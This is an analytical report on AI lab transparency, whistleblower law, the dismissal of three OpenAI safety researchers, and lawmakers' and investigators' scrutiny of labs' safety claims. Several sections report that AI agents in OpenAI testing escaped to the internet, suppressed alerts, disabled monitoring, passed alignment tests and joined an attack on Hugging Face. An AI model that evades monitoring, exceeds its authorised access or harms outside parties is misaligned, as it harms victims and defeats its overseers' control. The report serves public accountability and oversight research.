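Congress has not passed a comparable law. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with five colleagues from both parties, would cover contractors and former staff as well as current employees. It would protect reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum of 50 casualties. Employees who won their cases would get their jobs back and double their lost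 pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

Under this bill, a researcher could more easily describe neglected safety research as a failure to respond to a danger. The bill also adds members of Congress to the list of recipients, but it still excludes the press and the public. AIWI wants to add provisions that bar companies from using confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements to discourage protected reports, and that protect people who go public when reporting has failed or when the danger is serious and imminent.

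Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one. Democrats will then control both chambers, but it is unclear what their efforts on AI will look like, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

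Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could change California's rules. Introduced in July 2026, it would require frontier developers to publish safety plans and submit to outside review. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the office of one of the bill's authors said the act would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It isn't clear what would then happen to the whistleblower protections in SB 53.

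The European Union offers broader protection on paper. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers contractors, former staff and relatives who might suffer retaliation, which matters in an industry where couples often work for related companies. It also protects some people who go public, for instance when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. But the person must be reporting a breach, and doing little safety research isn't one in itself. Most frontier-lab researchers work in the United States, so probably few of them can rely on the directive.

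### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026 after investigating a leak. A month earlier, The Information had reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. According to the Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times, OpenAI's security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff saw that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt. He was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit, and had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

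The three gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, wrote that he lost his job over how he had communicated with METR, and that nobody specified what he had said or put anything in writing. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, quotes him as saying, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni said he was told that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she was told that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email.

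Their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, answers these charges. They denied leaking to The Information and said the article had harmed their efforts to get companies to agree on limits on models that people can't monitor. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and had coordinated with board members and senior executives. Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting. She said she had asked IT to remove that access, had opened a sensitive email by accident, and had reported this within minutes.

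OpenAI has added little detail to its general charge that the three mishandled sensitive information. It described a pattern of misconduct to Fortune and told NPR that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. In a 9 October statement reproduced by Financial Express, its research leaders wrote of a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said they generally keep employment matters private and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

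### What is agreed and what is disputed

Neither side disputes that some of the three used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, that Wang had access to the executive's inbox, or that talking to METR was part of Korbak's job. OpenAI said it hadn't approved Signal for this, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, including the one about embedding outside assessors.

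OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about whether confidential information reached Greenblatt. The researchers say they never shared any, and Greenblatt denies passing any to The Information. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what it thinks the researchers disclosed. METR declined to comment. The disappearing messages may have hurt the researchers, since the missing texts might have cleared them.

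They also disagree about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says the three broke "clear policies", but the researchers wrote that the company was working out its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. A dated copy of the policy, Balesni's authorisation to speak to Greenblatt and Wang's requests to the IT department would help settle this. OpenAI presumably has all of these records, but the public has seen none of them.

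The dispute about motive is harder to resolve. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he believed OpenAI fired him for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni thought the company had punished them for putting safety above its near-term interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI gave them no written reasons, so their suspicion is understandable.

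But there had been a real leak, and the investigators also questioned other employees. By the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI staff had signed the petition to slow the development of AI, and there is no sign that the company dismissed them as a group. The three had more contact with outsiders than most signers, which could have made them targets or given them more opportunities to break the rules.

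The dismissals of Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 also fit either explanation. Both had worked on the Superalignment team, and OpenAI accused them of leaking. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it wasn't clear what information was at issue. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, Aschenbrenner disputed the charge and said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Safety researchers often ask outsiders to comment on their ideas, so they would run into confidentiality rules more often than most staff, even at a company that welcomed their criticism.

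A lawsuit might bring out the evidence. Korbak could try to argue that SB 53 protected his internal warnings, since one of the catastrophic risks it lists is a model evading its developer's control. He would have to show that he had reasonable cause to believe in a specific and substantial danger, and that his warnings contributed to his dismissal. If he succeeded, OpenAI would have to prove its account of the dismissal to a demanding standard. His conversations with METR would be harder to defend, because the law doesn't list outside assessors among the recipients of protected disclosures.

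### How staff may speak after the dismissals

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were already saying they feared talking to outside organisations and raising safety concerns. His report is secondhand, and he has a grievance. But the three researchers' warning of a chilling effect could prove right even if OpenAI's account of the dismissals is entirely true. Staff who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing the same, so their safest response is to say less to outsiders.

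Private conversations between researchers at different organisations would probably suffer as much as forum comments like Gao's. Anyone who still criticises OpenAI in public is taking a bigger risk than before, so their sincerity is easier to believe. Wang wrote that OpenAI employees should oppose such dismissals, but those who did would risk breaking rules that the company hasn't explained.

More formal arrangements could replace some of what is lost. Around the start of October, Anthropic announced that METR staff would get "employee-like access" to its systems, and told its employees to share information with them. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Clear rules of this kind would let researchers answer an assessor's questions without wondering whether they could be fired for it.

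However, Anthropic's arrangement excludes some categories of information, including the internal designs (architectures) of its models, because of the risk of leaks. If OpenAI's contracts contain the same exclusion, outside assessors may not see the kind of design that Balesni and Korbak warned about, and the public will still depend on employees for early warning.

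## Statements under oath and answers to lawmakers

OpenAI and the three researchers it dismissed have argued mostly on X, where neither side has to answer the other's questions. Public officials can sometimes make people answer. Between August and November 2026, a city council, a group of House Democrats and a state attorney general all asked frontier labs about their internal safety practices. The council could put witnesses under oath and the attorney general could demand documents, but the House Democrats could not require a response.

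### What an oath changes

Prosecutors can charge a witness with perjury for deliberately lying under oath about something that matters to the inquiry, but it is very hard to convict anyone over an opinion. An oath therefore adds almost nothing when a lab official says that her company takes safety seriously, because nobody could prove that she thinks otherwise. It adds a lot if she says the company tested in March whether a model could help with biological weapons, because the company would have records of the test and colleagues could contradict her.

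Evasive answers are usually safe from perjury convictions too. In Bronston v. United States (1973), a lawyer had asked a businessman under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one, and didn't mention his own. The US Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction because the answer was literally true, and held that the lawyer should have pressed him.

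How much a hearing reveals depends heavily on the follow-up questions. Suppose a council member asks whether a lab keeps safety research secret, and the witness replies that the lab has published dozens of papers. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the question. A good questioner would then ask how many finished papers the company had refused to release in the past year. The witness might truthfully say that he doesn't know, especially if the company sent someone from its policy department. Lawyers normally advise witnesses beforehand to answer only what they are asked and never to guess. Sworn answers are therefore likely to be more accurate than podcast remarks like Nick Joseph's, but also much shorter.

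Questioning can also bring out how a witness knows something. In October 2025 a lawyer for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, questioned Ilya Sutskever under oath about the memos he had sent to OpenAI's directors in 2023. Sutskever said that much of the material came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and that he hadn't checked one claim about Altman's past with the executive who was supposed to be its source. The memos are still good evidence of what Sutskever believed, though he had learned some of it secondhand.

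A subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, can help a witness who wants to talk. A confidentiality agreement generally can't stop someone from obeying a subpoena, but a former employee who volunteers the same information might be sued.

### The New York City Council hearing

The New York City Council questioned the labs on 5 October 2026, while considering a package of AI bills from its speaker, Julie Menin. *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that it was the first hearing of all 51 members since 2022. Menin said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Meta also appeared. SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, did not attend despite a subpoena, and CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark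 AI oversight hearing* reports that the city was taking legal action.

The four officials who testified had different jobs. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) names Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI sent Morgan Dwyer, its head of policy development and operations, and Google and Meta sent AI policy directors, Alice Friend and Shane Cahill. Graham was probably best placed of the four to describe unpublished tests from his own work, while the others could honestly have said they didn't know the details.

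The officials outlined their companies' safety measures in general terms. An OpenAI executive had also written to the council before the hearing that "we test models for dangerous capabilities and concerning behavior" and that the company monitors for failures of its safeguards. Those claims could be true of a company with five testers or one with 500. Meta's statement that safety is "core to everything we do" is even harder to verify.

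None of the four officials would give Menin a figure for the risk of a catastrophe. She concluded that no company there could "quantify the risk of something cataclysmic happening" and called the answers "troubling at best". She also got no direct answer about who would be legally liable if a model caused serious financial harm or death.

The lack of a figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Any estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is a forecast, and a company that published one would invite questions from investors and future plaintiffs. Individual researchers are freer to guess. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had done so the previous month, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Personal estimates from some staff don't mean that their company has an agreed one.

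If Menin wanted to find out how much safety work the companies do, better questions would have been how many people do it, or how many tests found a problem that the company never published. The answers are in company records, and a witness who answered falsely would be taking a real risk.

### Facts and forecasts from former researchers

Much of the former researchers' testimony was also about the future. Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic over the race to build ever more powerful systems, told the council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path. Daniel Kokotajlo compared the field to psychology rather than engineering, because companies train their models instead of designing them. He said the industry might think it had solved the problem when it had "just applied some duct tape that will fall off later".

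An oath doesn't make such forecasts more reliable, but Gioino also reports a few factual claims. Kokotajlo said that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had received "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations", which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and that OpenAI took days to discover the attack. He had left OpenAI more than two years earlier, so he presumably relied on published reports and what others told him. Members of Congress had already concluded from the two companies' disclosures that the intrusion began several days before OpenAI knew of it.

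This is probably the closest the two sides came to a factual conflict, since OpenAI had told the council that it monitors for failures of its safeguards. But both statements can be true if OpenAI was monitoring its agents badly. Kokotajlo's remark about the scores is more interesting, because it implies that OpenAI's safety tests on these agents had missed the problem. A large amount of unpublished testing would not be very reassuring if most of it missed problems in the same way.

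Coxon said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies, "and people do not check it that carefully anymore". He had just worked at them, though he presumably saw some teams more than others. Anthropic and OpenAI could test his claim by measuring how long staff spend reviewing each change or how often reviewers send code back.

Turner's account was the most specific. He had left Google DeepMind in June after Google signed a Pentagon deal that he opposed. Testifying under subpoena, he said he had sent Demis Hassabis, then the lab's chief executive, 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed the material to two senior policy executives, Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter, who according to Turner "never finished evaluating it". Google signed the deal in the meantime.

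Turner's testimony is a rare description of safety work that came to nothing inside a lab. He named three people who could contradict him, and the emails should show when he sent the document and whether anyone replied. He was less well placed to know how far Dafoe and Larter had got with their evaluation. He also had a grievance, and told the council that he felt "ashamed of Demis and of working at Google". Gioino links the 25 pages to an essay on Turner's website about why he left, so Turner had probably made the main claim before he testified. Repeating it under oath was riskier for him if it was false, but the council probably learned little that his readers didn't know.

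### What lawmakers could not compel

Members of Congress have mostly had to rely on letters, and much depends on how they word their questions. In an early example, published in the summer of 2024, senators asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety" (Office of Sen. Schatz, 2024). The original pledge covered only computing power secured by July 2023 and only work on superintelligence, but the senators' question left out both limits. OpenAI therefore answered the question as asked when it replied about safety work across the whole company. People criticised the reply as evasive, though the senators' wording had made it easy for OpenAI to avoid discussing the original pledge.

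Greg Casar of Texas and 28 other House Democrats asked much more precise questions after the Hugging Face attack. Their letter to Altman of 10 August 2026 contained 23 numbered questions (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They asked how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet from a training or testing environment without permission, and how often in the past year models used inside the company had acted outside their authorised limits. They also asked whether OpenAI had monitored the agents, and about a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. In question 6, they asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned of such an incident.

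The Democrats were in the minority and couldn't issue subpoenas. Common Dreams' *Progressive Caucus Chair Leads Demand for AI CEOs to Testify* reports that Casar and 18 colleagues also urged Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, to have the chief executives testify under oath. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that only Johnson could make that happen. Lying to Congress can be a crime even without an oath, but the federal law on false statements mainly covers inquiries by committees and other official bodies. It probably doesn't cover replies to letters from individual members, and there is no penalty for leaving a question unanswered.

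OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after the deadline, and referred the lawmakers to its own publications and to reports by outside investigators. Casar (2026) answered two days later with a list of what was missing. OpenAI had not said how many times its models had accessed the internet without authorisation, although a footnote in its reply acknowledged earlier activity in May and June. It had neither confirmed nor denied that monitoring had been disconnected. It had not said how it classified the models under its internal risk policy, or whether the required safeguards were in place before the tests began.

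Anthropic also failed to answer the question that matters most here. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) quotes Casar's complaint that the company had not fully answered most of his questions. Anthropic had not said how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container, or whether it had told anyone.

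Casar wants to regulate these companies and had no reason to be generous to them, but his office linked to both replies, so readers can compare them with his questions. Either company might have left out a number because it was embarrassing or because nobody had finished counting. OpenAI was still reviewing its models' past behaviour at the time, so it could reasonably have declined to give a total. But the review doesn't explain why OpenAI wouldn't say how it had classified a model, which it must have known.

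### The warnings missing from OpenAI's reply

At the end of September, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said no extra security followed, according to DT Next's reprint of the article, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

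Reporters had seen the messages, so we don't have to rely on the employees' memory for what they wrote or how the executives answered, but the claim that nothing changed rests on the employees' word. The newspaper disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the lawsuit gives it little reason to risk misquoting emails that OpenAI also has. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company took all security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them, and recognised "a need to move faster". His statement, as reported, doesn't deny the exchange.

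The dismissal of the three safety researchers prompted Casar and 19 other House Democrats to write to Altman again on 29 October. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they complained that OpenAI's August reply had not mentioned the two employees' warnings. Question 6 had asked about warnings directly, so it would be hard for OpenAI to argue that the subject hadn't come up.

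Five days before its reply, OpenAI had published a report admitting that an internal team noticed in late May that models under test had reached the open internet. In *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone quote the company's concession that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. But that team noticed something that had already happened, whereas the two employees had told executives that the monitoring was inadequate, and the executives had put the schedule first. Admitting that would have been far more embarrassing than admitting that the company reacted slowly.

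Whoever drafted the reply may not have known about the emails, although at least some executives did. OpenAI avoided a false statement by leaving question 6 unanswered, because the emails would have disproved a plain "no". The public learned of the warnings only because employees showed their messages to reporters.

OpenAI later published evidence that seems to support the employees. At about the time of the second letter, it said that it had replayed the Hugging Face attack through its new monitoring systems, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. Known attacks are easier to catch, so the new monitors might have done worse in July. Still, the result suggests that better monitoring was possible and would have helped.

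In the October letter, the lawmakers asked 11 sets of questions, including whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to outside safety groups. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and set a deadline of 13 November. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a reply. The lawmakers will have more leverage from January 2027, when Democratic committee chairs can issue subpoenas.

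### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, already had that power. His office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued the company on 16 November. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing, in breach of the state's unfair competition law, and that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping while assuring the public that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight.

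IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. Casar had asked for similar counts in August and didn't get them. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI takes a state investigator with a subpoena more seriously than a letter from the minority party, but it may also have needed the extra weeks to finish counting, or may have given Bonta the figure voluntarily.

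A company gains nothing by exaggerating how often it loses control of its systems, so the true number is probably not much lower than 80. It could be higher, because OpenAI can count only the incidents it has noticed. But outsiders know the figure only through Bonta's complaint, and it isn't clear what counts as losing control. An agent that opened a forbidden web page and one that broke into another company might each count once. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which makes the other 79 sound similar to it, though they may not have been.

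Another allegation bears on a question that Casar said OpenAI had not answered. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's early October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. These may not be the same events as the disconnected monitors in the Reuters report. Bonta also cited a research report, published a month later, in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Much of his case therefore rests on safety findings that OpenAI released, which gives lawyers at other labs a new reason to discourage publication.

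OpenAI disputes the allegations. Pusateri said the suit appeared to "single out OpenAI over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", and described the company's response since July as extensive and transparent. Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, which is a better answer to the claim that OpenAI was unusually careless than to the claim that it misdescribed its testing. No court has ruled on any of this, and a complaint presents one side's selection of the worst facts.

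The fines are unlikely to worry OpenAI. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would owe $200,000, although the state could also try to count every misleading statement. The state is also asking for court-ordered changes and the surrender of profits, which could cost far more.

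The suit could eventually produce better evidence than anything at the New York hearing. To prove that OpenAI's assurances were misleading, the state has to show what OpenAI's testing was like, so the state's lawyers will want to see monitoring logs, staffing plans and internal warnings, and to question the people who wrote them. That could take years. If the two sides settle first, most of the material may never become public.

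### How much unpublished safety work came to light

Officials learned far more about failed safeguards than about research. They were investigating an attack, so they asked who had missed it and why, and nobody appears to have asked a lab for a list of its unpublished safety projects. The 80 incidents suggest a lot of unpublished work, because OpenAI staff had to find, investigate and classify them. Very little of that work would have become a research paper. It fits Calvin French-Owen's account of mostly practical, unpublished work, but has no bearing on Leo Gao's claim about research on existential risk.

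Executives still give their most flattering numbers when they are not under oath. Two days after California sued, Altman and Greg Brockman appeared at a New York Times conference, where Brockman said that OpenAI had moved 25% of its production engineers to security work around August. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* doesn't report how many engineers moved or for how long. Production engineers keep products running, so moving them to security is different from hiring safety researchers. But Brockman's claim is specific enough for the state's lawyers to check against staffing records if the case gets that far.

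At the same event, an interviewer asked Altman whether Anthropic's approach was safe. "I don't know," he said, "and I think they also don't really know what we're doing." Testifying under oath wouldn't have given him that knowledge, so officials who want to compare the labs will have to question each company separately.

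## Claims that outsiders were later able to check

A few claims about undisclosed safety work could later be checked against records, such as a company's test results or an outside investigator's findings. How well the claims held up depends heavily on how much the speaker claimed and who wrote the records.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and summarises its tests. In remarks published by the news site TechCrunch on 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, who led product for Gemini, said that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. She also said that Google had already done safety testing, including adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke a model into bad behaviour.

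Google published a card 13 days later, but it was only six pages long and left out the results of tests for severe risks. Google included them in a fuller version on 28 April. It eventually reported that the model had not reached any of the danger levels in its policy on severe risks, though it had set off an early warning for cyberattacks.

Doshi's claim held, but it was modest, and would have been true after either a week or three months of testing. The cards also don't make clear how much of the testing Google had finished by the day of release. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking a public commitment made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Their complaint was mainly about how little Google had disclosed and how late, and it gives no reason to think Doshi was wrong.

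### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a card, and safety researchers at rival labs criticised the company in public. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety and directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, replied on X that xAI had run "dangerous capability evaluations" on the model. He gave no results.

About five weeks later, xAI published a card dated 20 August that contained such tests, covering hacking ability and knowledge useful for making biological and chemical weapons. Hendrycks's claim was correct, and it would have been easier to disprove than Doshi's because he had named the kind of test. He also had more to lose than a company spokesman, since his work outside xAI depends on people trusting him about catastrophic risk.

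Hendrycks had claimed only that xAI ran the tests, but people who were glad to hear this may have assumed that the results were comforting too. xAI later reported that Grok 4 scored far above human experts on a test of practical virology, and that the company had added filters to block dangerous requests about biology and chemistry.

Google and xAI each wrote the records that confirmed these claims. The records still have some value, because staff who knew a result was invented could contradict it, and outsiders could run many of xAI's tests on the released model. But a company can run a test after somebody has claimed it already did, and its model card would look the same.

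### An unannounced pause at OpenAI

Sometimes outsiders learn of safety work that nobody had claimed. OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that the company had trained for long-running tasks and put into limited internal use. OpenAI paused access after the model failed in new ways that the existing pre-release tests had not caught. The company then used those failures to build new tests and improve the model's behaviour on long tasks.

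OpenAI did not announce the pause when it happened, and the public could not have noticed it because the model was not on sale. An employee who said that month that OpenAI did safety work nobody outside could see would have been right, but a sceptic counting papers would have found no evidence of it. The work consisted of spotting failures, restricting a model and writing new tests, much like the unpublished work Calvin French-Owen described.

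The account is easier to believe because it includes an embarrassing admission that OpenAI's own tests had missed the problem. But OpenAI still chose what to reveal and when, and no outsider appears to have checked how long the pause lasted or how well the new tests work.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and California's law

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and classified it as "high" risk for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at the high cyber level, to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety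 research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

OpenAI answered that the safeguards weren't required. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to the safety report released with the model, where it had written that the safeguards applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

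The two sides disagreed mostly about what OpenAI had promised. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, found the same documents unambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before the release. That seems right to me, because outsiders have little to check a company against if it waits to interpret its own rule until it needs an exception.

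The factual part of OpenAI's defence is also hard to check. The company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped a leading ranking for completing tasks autonomously. Apollo Research's list of its tests, *Scheming research*, adds some outside evidence. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-5.3-Codex had near-perfect scores on tasks that measure a model's ability to sabotage AI research, and did better than people. This doesn't mean that the model would sabotage research, but sabotage was one of the dangers the disputed safeguards were meant to address.

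California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation at the time, and no public ruling on this release appears to have followed, so OpenAI's claim that it complied remains unresolved.

### What investigators found at OpenAI

After disclosing the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders look at internal records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who worked for METR, and Greenblatt, who was under contract to it, published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

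The investigators' access confirmed OpenAI's main claim that its agents had carried out the attack, but it also gave the public a very different sense of the scale. OpenAI had spoken of two powerful systems going rogue, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. According to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a shared board and around 700 had joined the attack. Both descriptions can be true, because many agents can run on one model, but few readers of OpenAI's description would have guessed that so many agents were involved.

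The investigators had far less freedom than an employee. They spent six days on the premises, and OpenAI limited their inquiry to the week of the attack. OpenAI's own report, published the same day, covered the two months of agent activity in less depth, and its account of the earlier weeks never received a comparable outside check. The two employees who warned executives about poor monitoring did so months before the attack, so an inquiry into one week in July was unlikely to come across their emails.

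The three investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Wijk said the AI analysis was often swayed by the rogue agents' own reasoning and called it "very credulous". The investigators stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that OpenAI didn't remove the most important findings, though the investigators may have missed some.

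### Anthropic's "factor of 2"

METR could compare public and private statements more directly at Anthropic. In a risk report published in August 2026, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The pace matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to test each model and fix any problems.

METR also read the private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. In the private report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less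 than two".

The public claim was thus defensible as arithmetic but somewhat misleading about how confident Anthropic was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with the company that its models in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which outsiders had waited up to three months to learn.

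Anthropic's February report on Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR drew on non-public material and judged that the report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. METR said in May that it expected Anthropic to update the public version.

METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible,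 and outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered.

### Why these cases are not a success rate

It is tempting to count the cases and conclude that labs usually tell the truth about unseen work.

| Claim | Wait for a record | Who wrote the record | Did the claim hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google had safety-tested Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 days, then 25 for a fuller card | Google | Yes |
| xAI had run dangerous-capability tests on Grok 4 | About five weeks | xAI | Yes |
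| OpenAI had paused internal use of a model | Disclosed afterwards | OpenAI | No outside check |
| OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex complied with SB 53 | No ruling yet | Nobody | Disputed |
| OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a test | More than a month | OpenAI and outside investigators | Yes, but the scale was much larger than it sounded |
| AI had not yet doubled the pace of Anthropic's research | Up to three months | METR, using Anthropic's data | Partly |

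These six are not a random sample. Google and xAI chose to publish their cards, and a lab that had skipped its tests could have kept quiet or run them late. Suppose labs make 100 claims about unseen tests in a year, and 60 are true. If they later release records for 30 of the true claims and two of the false ones, outsiders will see 30 of 32 claims, or 94%, hold up, although only 60% of all the claims were true.

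Other cases have the opposite selection bias. Investigators went to OpenAI because something had gone badly wrong there, and a test that worked would not have prompted an investigation. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

Six cases would also be too few even if someone had picked them fairly. If only 55% of a lab's claims were true, five claims chosen at random would still all be true about once in 20 tries.

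The bigger problem is that the confirmed claims were easy to confirm, because Google and xAI had to show only that certain tests existed. None of the six cases tested a claim about how much unpublished safety research a lab has. OpenAI's 20% compute pledge might have provided such a test, but it was never audited.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An outsider who works inside a lab can choose some claims to check before knowing the results. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for a first round of such work. Mowshowitz reproduces much of the announcement, in which OpenAI promised the assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points during training).

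| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with agreed models, periods and contacts |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | One training run; a second study, of monitoring, depends on further agreement |
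| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, comes closest to examining the unpublished work itself. It will read selected internal tests, transcripts from earlier runs and OpenAI's written arguments that its models are safe. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it will not accept payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will see only the results for released models.

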